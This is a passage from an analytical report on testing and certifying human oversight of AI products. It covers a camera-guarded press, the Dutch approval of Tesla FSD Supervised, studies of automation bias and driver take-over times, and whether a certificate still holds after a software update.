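Other headings concern the reaction timeframe, overload and conflict, and limits on the remaining risk when the buyer has to provide the oversight. One covers the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", so the drafters expect that some systems will act too quickly for a person to step in. Unlike the movement of a ram, a biometric match can be delayed until someone reviews it, and the draft's separate requirements for remote biometric identification include technical measures to stop the system from releasing an unreviewed match.

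The draft's clause on testing for automation bias takes up less than a page. An assessor could test for it by hiding a dummy hand near the die while the screen shows that the area is clear, and counting how many operators notice the hand before they start the press. Other operators would do the same task without the screen. If they noticed the hand more often, the screen would be making people less careful.

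ISO and IEC have also been drafting ISO/IEC 42105, which gives guidance on human oversight of AI systems. An assessor could take ideas for tests from it, but guidance contains no requirements that a product could meet or fail.

### A supervisor is too slow for the press

Suppose a hand moves towards the die at 1.6 metres per second, a little slower than in the assessment of the table saw. If the camera and the press together need 0.3 seconds to detect the hand and stop the ram, the hand travels 1.6 × 0.3 = 0.48 metres in that time. The press is safe if the camera's detection zone extends at least that far from the die.

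Now suppose the camera only sounds an alarm and a supervisor has to press the stop button. One second is a good reaction time for someone already watching with a finger near the button. The total time becomes 1.3 seconds, and in that time the hand travels 2.08 metres. A worker who feeds metal by hand stands within arm's length of the die, so the hand would arrive long before the ram stopped. If the hand starts half a metre away, it arrives after 0.31 seconds, which leaves the supervisor about a hundredth of a second to react.

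The stop has to be automatic, because better training or a larger button cannot close this gap. A claim that people control the press can't mean that a person will save a hand already moving towards the die.

People can still control much of what happens before and after that moment. They can decide which jobs and gloves are suitable for the press, refuse to start a stroke, stop production when the lens is dirty, and keep the press off until someone has investigated a near miss. The stop button is still useful for slower problems, such as a jammed metal sheet. An assessor can test each of these abilities, and a certificate should name the ones it covers.

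A person's ability to prevent harm depends on how quickly it develops. The operator of an office cooling system may have an hour to reverse a bad decision, but a driver usually has a few seconds. Driver assistance is therefore a harder test of human control, and one recent approval has produced an unusual amount of public evidence.

### What UN Regulation 171 requires

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver control assistance systems, which steer, brake and accelerate while the driver remains responsible. It entered into force in September 2024. UNECE is the UN commission whose rules many countries, including EU members, use to approve vehicles.

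The regulation requires the car to monitor whether the driver is still involved. The car issues a hands-on request when the driver should hold the wheel and an eyes-on request when the driver should look at the road. According to Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands*, the regulation also requires measures against overreliance, including signals the driver can see, hear or feel.

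Monitoring the eyes matters because a driver can hold the wheel without watching the road. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation, cites a 2006 study of everyday driving. The study found that glances away from the road of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 56 metres in two seconds.

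Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD Supervised, uses cameras and a neural network to drive on motorways and city streets while the driver watches. It did not fit the regulation, so Tesla applied for a new-technology exemption under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law. Applicants must show that the technology is at least as safe as the existing rules require, according to the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026).

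Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's summary of its evidence, lists five exemptions that it requested. The car would be able to:

- start manoeuvres itself on motorways, and leave out hands-on requests, as long as it can monitor the driver visually
- do the same on other roads
- start a manoeuvre whatever the monitoring has detected about the driver, even if a warning is already showing
- exceed the regulation's limit on sideways acceleration
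- in some cases, exceed the speed limit it has detected in order to match the surrounding traffic

The exemption for manoeuvres during a warning matters most for human control. It lets the car begin a lane change even when its own monitoring suggests that nobody is ready to correct a mistake. Without the exemption, the car has to hold back from some manoeuvres if the driver seems inattentive. Tesla would reply that a car that drives well may be safer completing a sensible manoeuvre than waiting for a distracted driver. That could be true, but the argument relies on the car driving well rather than on the driver being in control.

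### What the Dutch authority tested

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD Supervised on 10 April 2026, the system's first approval in Europe. RDW is a public authority, not a private certifier, and its approval gives legal permission to use the system on the road. The approval was provisional and at first applied only in the Netherlands.

According to RDW, sensors check that the driver's eyes are on the road and that their hands are free to take the wheel. An inattentive driver gets a series of signals, and a driver who is repeatedly inattentive temporarily loses access to the system. If the driver does not respond at all, the car slows to a controlled stop. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026) reported that drivers must also complete a tutorial and a quiz before they first use the system.

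RDW described its work in more detail in June, after questions in the Dutch parliament. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* gives these figures:

- more than 18 months of assessment
- more than 3,000 hours of testing, on test tracks and public roads
- more than 1,000 test runs by RDW itself
- data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe

The 3,000 test hours cannot account for all 1.8 million kilometres, because that would mean an average speed of 600 kilometres per hour. Most of the distance must come from other driving, presumably Tesla's. RDW says it checked how Tesla collected the data and had its own data experts review the company's statistical analysis. RDW's assessment went considerably further than the document review that UL Solutions described for UL 3115, because RDW also drove the car itself, in busy cities and extreme weather, and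 used its own equipment.

RDW concluded that the system met the requirements and that its correct use contributes to road safety. In April it also called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". In June it made the weaker claim that the system was "at least as safe". Both times it attributed this to the continuous and strict monitoring of the driver.

RDW's conclusion therefore depends heavily on driver monitoring, for which it published no results. Its two statements do not report how often the monitoring recognises an inattentive driver or how quickly drivers take over after a warning. RDW may well have measured both, but it says it cannot always give details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during an approval.

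### What Tesla's figures show about drivers

Tesla published much more data than RDW. It reports that cars using FSD Supervised in North America had 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road, than Teslas driven manually with active safety features. This is relevant to human control because it measures the driver and the system together. If the two together crash less often than a driver alone, supervision may be working well enough even if drivers sometimes look away.

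But the drivers chose when to use the system. They may have used it more on clear days and driven themselves through roadworks and snow. Tesla acknowledges that the comparison does not account for weather, traffic density, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and cannot establish cause and effect.

In Europe, Tesla's engineering fleet drove 793,000 miles, or about 1.28 million kilometres, without a collision that the company attributed to the system. By the same calculation as for the press camera, the true rate of such collisions could be as high as one in about 425,000 kilometres. This is useful evidence about ordinary collisions but almost none about deaths, which are far too rare to show up over such a distance. The engineering drivers may also have supervised the system more carefully than a commuter would.

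On fixed routes through six European cities, the system passed 98.9 percent of 6,974 roundabout tests and failed about 77. Tesla recorded no safety-critical event in any test on these routes, so the failures may have been minor. At that rate, a commuter who passes four roundabouts a day would see one failure about every three weeks. A driver who has to correct the car that rarely may find it hard to stay ready.

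To support the exemption for manoeuvres during a warning, Tesla examined 513 million lane changes in North America. In the seven seconds before the lane change, the monitoring system had warned the driver in 2.5 percent of cases and had issued an eyes-on request in 0.6 percent. Tesla considers this evidence of high attentiveness, but 2.5 percent is about 12.8 million lane changes.

The figure also includes only the inattention that the monitoring detected. If the camera missed a driver who was daydreaming, that lane change would count as attentive. An independent check would need another measure of attention, such as the judgments of people who watch recordings of drivers without knowing whether the car issued a warning. Tesla did track drivers' mirror checks and glances in its European engineering cars, and in more than 90 percent of lane changes the driver made at least one relevant check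 before the car crossed the line.

### Objections to the approval

Tesla began the process in November 2024 with a letter to RDW that linked to its own safety report. NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026) summarises a Reuters investigation in which researchers called the statistics misleading. Tesla had claimed that the system was up to ten times safer than human drivers. The researchers objected that Tesla compared crashes serious enough to set off its cars' airbags with American figures that included milder crashes, and that the average American car is older and lacks newer safety technology.

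RDW replied that it had not relied only on Tesla's data. It compared test cars that had the system with recent Teslas that did not. This answers the objection about old cars, but it doesn't show whether the test drivers drove like ordinary owners. If they were professionals, some of the difference could be due to their driving.

ETSC (2026) raised a more basic objection in a letter to European ministers, asking how RDW had assessed overreliance and whether anyone had shown that drivers remain attentive "over months of ordinary use, not on a test track". ETSC accepts that monitoring can reduce overreliance but sees no evidence that monitoring eliminates it. The objection is strong because an 18-month assessment doesn't necessarily follow any one driver for long.

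ETSC also mentioned two American investigations into the system, one into cars that ran red lights and the other into cars that failed to warn drivers when the cars' cameras had degraded. The missing warnings matter for human control because a driver who gets no warning has less reason to be ready. In September a US congressman asked the American road safety regulator whether Tesla's driver monitoring works, after people had filmed 43 Tesla drivers asleep at the wheel (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). RDW responds to such comparisons by saying that American and European cars run different software. The European version therefore may not have the same faults, but the difference in software does not show that it lacks them.

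Popa also reported that Tesla had asked to keep the safety file behind the European approval sealed. Outsiders can examine the statistics in Tesla's online summary, but the summary refers to a separate report for details of the driver monitoring.

### How other countries responded

Other EU countries may recognise the Dutch approval before an EU-wide decision. Lithuania did so first, followed by Estonia, as ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026) reported in May. By 13 November, 11 countries permitted the system, according to Herger's *Tesla FSD Now Permitted in 11 European Countries* (2026).

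Finland published the most detailed questions about whether a driver can really take over. Traficom's specialist Jukka Juhola described monitoring and intervention by the driver as "the system's primary means of risk management". He said that a driver whose hands are off the wheel needs an extra step to regain control. The wheel may be turning at that moment, and some Teslas have an unusually shaped wheel that is harder to grip. At 80 kilometres per hour, the car travels about 11 metres in each additional half-second.

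Traficom was generally positive about the system and thought it often made safer decisions than a person. But it noted that the car can react faster than a human in some situations, so a driver may have to anticipate a mistake before the car makes it. An assessor who measures only the time between a warning and the driver's response would miss these cases, because a sudden mistake may come without a warning.

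Finland recognised the Dutch approval on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026). By then the public argument had shifted to speed. Drivers could let the system exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50 percent, but in Finland it could not go above the motorway maximum of 120 kilometres per hour. Traficom reported that the 50 percent margin was allowed because the car may misread a sign and because a car that keeps strictly to the limit may disrupt faster traffic.

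Sweden said it would vote for EU-wide approval only if Tesla removed the speeding function, according to newmobility.news' *Sweden asks EU to reject Tesla FSD over speeding issues* (2026). ETSC argued in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) that the function was unlawful. Stan's *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (2026) reported that Germany agreed to support approval with a margin of 10 percent, and that Tesla offered to change a name the German ministry considered misleading.

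RDW approved the lower speed margin for Tesla's FSD, now called Tesla Assisted Driving, on 3 November, according to Afonso (2026) in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. The margin returns to zero each time the car starts, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). On a road with a limit of 80 kilometres per hour, the highest setting used to allow 120 and now allows 88. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a car at 120 carries 2.25 times as much energy into a crash as one at 80, while a car at 88 carries 1.21 times as much.

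Several countries objected to the old margin because it gave the driver more control over the car. A test of human control can show that the car obeys the driver, but authorities still have to decide which instructions it should obey. The lower margin and the new name are improvements, but neither changes how reliably the car detects an inattentive driver or how long that driver needs to take the wheel.

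EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, together representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Italy's endorsement in November brought Tesla to 12 states (Prior, 2026, *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*). The member states may vote on 15 December (ETSC, 2026, *Q&A*), but Matta reported on 4 December that the European Commission still wanted changes because of safety concerns (2026, *Tesla FSD*).

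The general rules are also changing in Tesla's favour. GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, has adopted draft amendments to Regulation 171 that strengthen driver monitoring but also extend hands-off driving and manoeuvres that the car starts itself. Norway's representative welcomed the better monitoring but warned that assisted driving might come too close to automated driving. As assisted driving gets closer to automated driving, the driver has less to do, but the law still treats the driver as in control.

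### Ratings of the safeguards

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, tests the safeguards themselves. In March 2024 it published ratings of 14 driver assistance systems. To earn the top rating, a system has to meet criteria such as these:

- It monitors both where the driver is looking and whether their hands are ready to steer.
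- It uses several kinds of alert, which escalate quickly.
- If the driver does not respond, it slows the car and stays unavailable for the rest of the drive.
- The driver has to start or confirm each lane change.
- It does not work if the driver's seat belt is unfastened.

No system earned the top rating, "good". One from Lexus was rated "acceptable", two were "marginal" and 11 were "poor", including Tesla's Autopilot and the version of Full Self-Driving then on sale in the United States. The ratings do not apply to the European system, which has different software.

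RDW named hands-free systems from BMW and Ford as examples of similar technology already approved in Europe, but the Institute rated American systems from both companies as poor. Being "at least as safe" as other systems, as RDW concluded, may therefore not be a high standard for keeping drivers attentive. The comparison is imperfect because RDW judged overall safety, while the Institute graded only the safeguards, not how often the cars crashed.

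The two also disagree about what control requires. The Institute marks a system down if it changes lanes without the driver's agreement, while Tesla asked the EU to allow such lane changes. A driver who has to confirm each lane change takes part in the decision and has a reason to check the mirror. A driver who only supervises has to notice that the car has started to change lanes and stop it if necessary, which leaves less time to correct the same mistake.

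The Institute's method would suit a certifier well because its criteria are public, an engineer can repeat the tests, and a buyer can see which safeguard is missing. But engineers who deliberately look away from the road can only establish that the car issues its warnings, not whether an owner who has heard the same warning hundreds of times still responds.

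## Do people keep control once they have the means?

A stop button can pass every functional test and still go unused. One cause is automation bias, where an operator believes the camera's message that the die is clear and so sees no reason to press the button. Operators can also fail to press it because they are bored or looking at a phone. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from experiments with doctors and drivers.

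### Experts follow wrong advice too

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

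Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of the images correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82 to 46 percent. Some of that gap may be due to correct suggestions helping the radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated. A real product would presumably make fewer mistakes and so mislead radiologists less often, but they would also have less reason to be suspicious of it.

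*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73 percent on diagnostic reasoning, against 85 percent for the others. About 70 percent of the participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether training reduced automation bias, but it does show that training did not remove it.

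Other studies are more encouraging about experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated 23 percent of scans as unremarkable, down from 63 percent without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63 percent as unremarkable either way, though their result is based on only 30 ratings. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. In all four, experts did tasks that fitted their own work, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result.

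An operator who has run the same press for years may therefore resist bad advice better than a supervisor who watches a process on a screen but has never worked on it. An assessor should test the people who will do the job.

Asking people whether they feel in control is a poor way to find out whether they are. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced hidden defects. Participants who missed the defects were often highly confident, and some ran only generic checks that gave no evidence of the defect. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a clearer display of what an AI agent had done and assumed. With it, people found errors faster and felt surer of their decisions, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

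### What drivers learn in a month

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied 14 first-time users of partial automation who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. The car measured attention only by detecting slight turns of the wheel. If it detected none, it showed a silent reminder, then added sounds, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The drivers covered 12,161 miles with the system on and received 3,858 reminders.

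| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a first reminder | 3.45 seconds | 3.08 seconds |
| Reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

Around the reminders, the drivers spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things. They had learned how long they could ignore the car before it did something unpleasant, and in 126 cases they satisfied its check with a knee or another part of the body. An assessor who looked only at the second and third rows would miss this and conclude that the drivers had become more attentive.

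The sample is small, and one driver caused 12 of the 16 lockouts. A knee on the wheel would also be less likely to fool a camera that watches the driver's eyes. But drivers could learn the timing of eyes-on requests in the same way and glance up just often enough.

*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) followed three groups, 29 people in total, who drove a Volvo for four weeks. All three groups were more likely to be distracted with the automation on than when driving unaided. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third, recruited from people who drove a lot on motorways, was distracted more than 30 percent of the time throughout, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). The software also differed between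 the groups, so the study cannot establish why the third behaved differently. An assessor running a two-week trial would have missed the change in the first two groups, and that change may have continued after the four weeks ended.

### How long it takes to take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. On average, drivers needed 2.72 seconds to take over after a warning or a critical event. A car at 100 kilometres per hour travels about 76 metres in that time. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds, or another 37 metres.

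Drivers are probably slower than these averages suggest. Most of the studies tested the same people more than once, and drivers were about a second faster the second time. The averages also usually left out cases where a driver did not respond at all. Zhang and colleagues point out that crashes depend on the slowest drivers, such as one who has fallen asleep, and that their analysis provides little information about such extremes. But drivers took longer when they had more time, so a slow response in a test that allows plenty of time does not prove that someone would be slow in an emergency. Only five of the studies used a real car.

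*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examined 6,206 take-overs recorded on real roads in which the driver stayed in the lane or behind another car. In 65.6 percent of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the system had switched off. Many drivers step in without a warning, so a test that measures response time from a warning would miss them.

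In 2,031 of the take-overs, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 percent of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. This is not necessarily the driver's fault, because a car keeps closing until the brakes have slowed it enough. But an assessor who stops measuring when the driver takes over stops too early. The recordings leave out the most worrying drivers, those who should have taken over and never did.

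### When most objections are mistaken

Suppose the press camera reports before each stroke that the die is clear, and the operator has to confirm the message. The message is wrong once in 1,000 strokes, perhaps because a tool or a hand is still in the die. The operator catches 80 percent of the wrong messages but also rejects 5 percent of the correct ones.

In 100,000 strokes, the camera gives 100 wrong messages, and the operator objects to 80 of them. It also gives 99,900 correct messages, and the operator objects to 4,995 of those. Only 80 of the 5,075 objections are justified, or about 1.6 percent. In general, if p is the share of wrong messages, h the share of them that the operator catches and f the share of correct messages that the operator objects to, the justified share is:

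ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

A more accurate camera makes the operator look worse, because a smaller share of the operator's objections is justified even though their eyesight and judgement are the same. If the camera were wrong only once in 10,000 strokes, that share would be about 0.16 percent.

The value of such an operator depends on what happens after an objection. The operator makes about 62 needless objections for each justified one. If each needless objection delays the press by ten seconds, catching one wrong message takes roughly ten minutes of production, which is worthwhile if it saves someone's hand. Objections can do more harm than good when the person's decision replaces the machine's, as when a manager overrules software that ranks job applicants. If every needless objection turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the manager would fix 80 mistakes and introduce 4,995.

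The larger problem is that the operator learns from needless objections. In a shift of 2,000 strokes, they object about 100 times and are right once or twice. After each needless objection, they look into the die, find it clear and have one more reason to believe the camera, so they may want stronger evidence before objecting again. The table shows what signal detection theory, a standard model of such decisions, predicts if only this threshold changes and the operator remains as good at telling a clear die from an obstructed one. It again covers 100,000 strokes with 100 wrong messages.

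| Correct messages the operator objects to | Needless objections | Wrong messages caught | Justified objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 80 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 999 | 56 | 5.3% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 27 | 21% |

The operator in the last row rarely interrupts production and is right much more often, so a manager might well prefer them, even though they let through 73 of the 100 wrong messages.

Experiments on visual search support this prediction. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 picture in 100 did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted considerably more evidence before reporting one,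 but their ability to recognise targets did not reliably change. The shift in how much evidence they wanted was larger when they learned after every picture whether they had been right, roughly as an operator does by looking into the die. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average may be exaggerated. Few of the studies tested targets rarer than 1 picture in 100, although a good AI system's errors would be rarer than that.

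Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) favour a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, based on an experiment with 60 people. If they are right, telling operators to object more readily will not help much, because the operators who miss an error are thinking about something else. Both explanations could be true of the same person on the same shift.

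### The dispute over oversight rules

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He wrote that people often can't do what the rules expect of them, so the rules make flawed systems look acceptable and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to have evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt it.

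His argument was about governments, but it fits the press quite well. A maker whose camera misses gloved hands could write in the manual that the operator must check the die before every stroke. This wouldn't improve the camera, but it would let the maker blame the operator after an accident. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) also warn about arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to prevent it.

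Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful and set out four conditions for effective oversight. The person must be able to influence the system and its effects, know enough about the situation, have enough self-control to do the job, and have intentions that fit the role. A stop button meets only part of the first condition. A tired operator may lack the self-control, and one who is paid a bonus for each finished part may have intentions that don't fit the role.

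Like Green, someone who accepts the four conditions would reject a system whose overseer cannot meet them. The two positions differ mainly in whether they expect overseers to meet the conditions. The evidence favours Green where a person has to catch rare errors quickly, as in a car or at a press. It is more favourable to oversight where experts do familiar work with time to think, although the mammography results are a reason not to rely on expertise alone.

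### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Dratsch suggested several remedies to RSNA, the North American radiology society, including showing the probability of each AI output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial of a related idea, in which 72 doctors with AI training judged six cases. The recommendations for three of the cases contained errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light with a score for each recommendation. They did 7.6 percentage points better than the other half (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

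That is a useful gain, but the score averaged ratings from three other language models, so the doctors had help from more AI. The method should work less well for mistakes that all the models share. On the press, for example, if a second network also missed the grey glove, it would show a green light.

Planted test errors have better support than training. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for rare target letters on a screen. They mixed in extra pictures that always contained a target and gave feedback after each one. The students then found more of the real targets, rising from 68 to 76 percent in one experiment, without more false alarms. Many countries already require something similar at airports, where software projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of bags. They use it mainly to train and monitor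 staff.

Planted errors also raise the share of the operator's objections that are justified. If the press maker adds 20 staged obstructions to the shift of 2,000 strokes and the operator still catches 80 percent, that share rises from 1.6 percent to about 15 percent, which gives the operator more reason to take their own doubts seriously.

But in the experiments, planting targets helped students find only the kind that was planted. When all the extra pictures showed one letter, students became no better at finding the other. A factory that planted only bare dummy hands should not expect operators to get better at noticing gloved ones. It would have to keep adding new types as it learned about them, and it could not plant failures that no one had thought of.

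Workload limits are plausibly justified, particularly if mind wandering causes many of the misses, but it is harder to say what the limit should be. Justifying a limit of 30 minutes at the screen would require evidence that people in that job still catch errors after 25 minutes and no longer do after an hour. The trials with doctors cannot provide that evidence, because they measured a single short session.

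### What a certifier could test

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI in drug development, treats human review as a safety control that needs its own validation. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. For the press, that means comparing the camera alone with the camera and operator together. If the two together prevent no more accidents than the camera alone, the operator adds no protection, even if the button works well.

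Such a trial needs people like the future users rather than the maker's own engineers. Operators from several factories could work at the press for a week with their usual production targets, while a light curtain protects them in case the camera fails. During the week, the assessor would introduce one fault without warning, such as a frozen picture or a dummy hand that the software has been set to ignore, and record how the operator responds.

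The faults have to be deliberate because natural ones are too rare. If the system errs once in 1,000 decisions, a person who reviews 500 a day would take about 120 working days to meet 60 errors. The assessor should also count needless interventions. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* recommends similar measures for rare errors in medical laboratories, such as the rate of false alerts and the work of reviewing them.

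An assessor who shows each operator 20 faults in an afternoon gets plenty of data, but from people who have learned to expect faults. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists working without AI read a test set with far more cancers than normal. They found a markedly higher share of the cancers than the original screening had, but also raised more false alarms. Even if each operator faces only one surprise fault, they have to agree to take part, and knowing that a fault may come will make some of them more watchful than usual.

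With one fault each, 60 operators give a fairly rough answer. If 48 of them respond correctly, the true share among similar operators is probably between 68 and 88 percent. These are rough costs for the operators' time, assuming €40 per hour and a 40-hour week:

| Trial | Operators | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type of fault, in a one-hour session | 60 | 60 | €2,400 |
| One type of fault, during a working week | 60 | 2,400 | €96,000 |
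| Four types of fault, during a working week | 240 | 9,600 | €384,000 |
| Evidence that at most 1% of operators fail, with no failures allowed | 300 | 12,000 | €480,000 |

The figures leave out observers, equipment and analysis, and the factory could recover some of the money by selling the parts made during the trial. Even so, the one-hour session costs a fortieth as much as the week-long trial. It is also likely to give the maker a better result, because the operators are fresh and have had no time to start trusting the camera. A certifier that competes for customers will find it hard to insist on the week-long trial.

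Field data could reduce the cost for products that record their own use. Wang and Zhou's full collection holds 16,446 take-overs from 364 drivers, far more than a certifier could stage. A certifier could ask a car maker for such recordings from owners who have had the system for several months, including every case where the driver did not respond. An honest certificate for a press maker that cannot afford a long trial or a large fleet would make a narrower claim. It could state that the button stops the ram within 0.15 seconds, and that nobody has tested whether operators press it in time.

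## Does a certificate survive an update?

An assessor examines one version of a product. If the press maker installs a new network a month later, the assessor's results no longer apply to the camera that workers rely on. Makers, certifiers and authorities therefore need a rule for which changes require a new check.

### How products change after assessment

Makers often have good reasons to retrain a network. For example, if a customer reports that the camera misses black gloves, the maker might add pictures of black gloves and train the network again. Training adjusts all the network's numbers together, so the new version may also respond differently to bare hands or white gloves, which nobody intended. An engineer who corrects ordinary code can usually trace which other parts of the program depend on the corrected lines, but nobody can do this reliably for a network.

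The maker can then send the new version over the internet to every press in use. An update can affect detection even if the network stays the same, for example by compressing the pictures more heavily before the network receives them.

A camera could also keep learning on the press, adjusting to the pictures from its factory. A thousand presses might then run a thousand different networks, none identical to the one the assessor tested.

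Performance can also fall even if nobody has changed the product. The factory might install white LED lamps or buy gloves in a different fabric, or cleaning might gradually scratch the lens. Engineers call this drift. A rule that requires a new check after a modification does not cover drift, so someone has to keep measuring how many hands the camera misses.

### A better average can hide a new danger

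Suppose the old version of the press camera detects 99.0 percent of hands and the new one 99.3 percent. The update fixes half the old errors, but the camera now misses 0.2 percent of hands that it used to detect. These rates are far too high for a camera that works without other protection, but they keep the arithmetic simple. In 100,000 staged reaches, the results would be:

| | New version detects the hand | New version misses it |
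|---|---|---|
| Old version detected the hand | 98,800 | 200 |
| Old version missed it | 500 | 500 |

Total misses fall from 1,000 to 700, but whether the update is safe depends on who the 200 new misses affect. Suppose they all involve white gloves, which appear in 1,000 of the reaches, and the old version detected every one of those. In a factory where everyone wears white gloves, the miss rate then rises from zero to 20 percent, although the average for all factories has improved.

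Workers may also have adapted to the old camera. If they know it misses black gloves, they take extra care when wearing them. They have no reason to be careful with white gloves, because the camera has always detected them.

If the accuracy figure counts false alarms as errors, it can rise even when the camera misses more hands. For example, if an update removes 500 false alarms but adds 200 missed hands in 100,000 cases, accuracy rises from 99.0 to 99.3 percent.

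A regression test checks for things that used to work and no longer do. The assessor runs both versions on the same reaches and lists every hand that only the old version detected. With 1,500 reaches chosen at random, the list has about a 95 percent chance of containing at least one hand. An assessor who compared only the totals would see about 15 misses for the old version and 10 or 11 for the new one, and would probably approve the update.

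Testing each type of glove separately takes far fewer reaches. Fourteen reaches in white gloves give the same 95 percent chance of finding the problem, if someone thinks to test white gloves. The maker should therefore keep a collection of difficult cases, including every near miss that customers report, and run each new version on all of them.

Because the developers will use this collection repeatedly, it can show only that known problems have not returned. The assessor still needs fresh examples to estimate the miss rate after the update. A practical rule for accepting updates would limit the miss rate separately for each type of glove and lighting. Rejecting every update that causes even one new error would be too strict, since almost any retraining fixes some errors and introduces others.

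### Who decides that a change needs a new check

The four systems in this table handle changes differently.

| System | What triggers a new check | Who decides | Treatment of planned changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 43(4) | A substantial modification | The provider, or the notified body that issued the certificate | Exempt if the first assessment covered them |
| US change control plans for medical devices | A significant change outside the authorised plan | The maker at first, but the regulator can disagree | No new application if the maker follows the plan |
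| UN Regulation 156 for vehicles | An update that affects a type-approved system | The maker at first, then the approval authority | No general exemption |
| UL 3115 certification | Yearly surveillance and the end of the certificate's three-year term | UL Solutions | No exemption that UL Solutions appears to have published |

Under the AI Act, a substantial modification is a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment. It must also either affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or change the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) specifically exempts changes to systems that keep learning, if the provider determined those changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The general definition seems to exempt planned updates to fixed networks too.

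A provider that checks its own compliance also judges whether a change is substantial. Under the Annex VII procedure, the provider must inform the notified body of any change that could affect compliance. The notified body then decides whether to carry out a new assessment or add a supplement to the certificate.

The exemption protects people only if the plan contains the right limits. Suppose a provider's plan permits any update that keeps overall accuracy at 99.0 percent or more. The update that misses white gloves would qualify, and no outsider would have to review it. If the plan instead limited the miss rate for each type of glove to 1 percent, the same update would not be exempt. An assessor should therefore examine the plan as closely as the first version of the product.

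For the press camera itself, the Machinery Regulation defines a substantial change more narrowly. An unplanned change is substantial only if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk and the machine then needs certain additional protection, such as a guard that requires changes to the safety control system. An update the maker planned might never meet this definition. However, a maker with a type-examination certificate must also inform the notified body of changes that may affect the camera's compliance and get additional approval for them.

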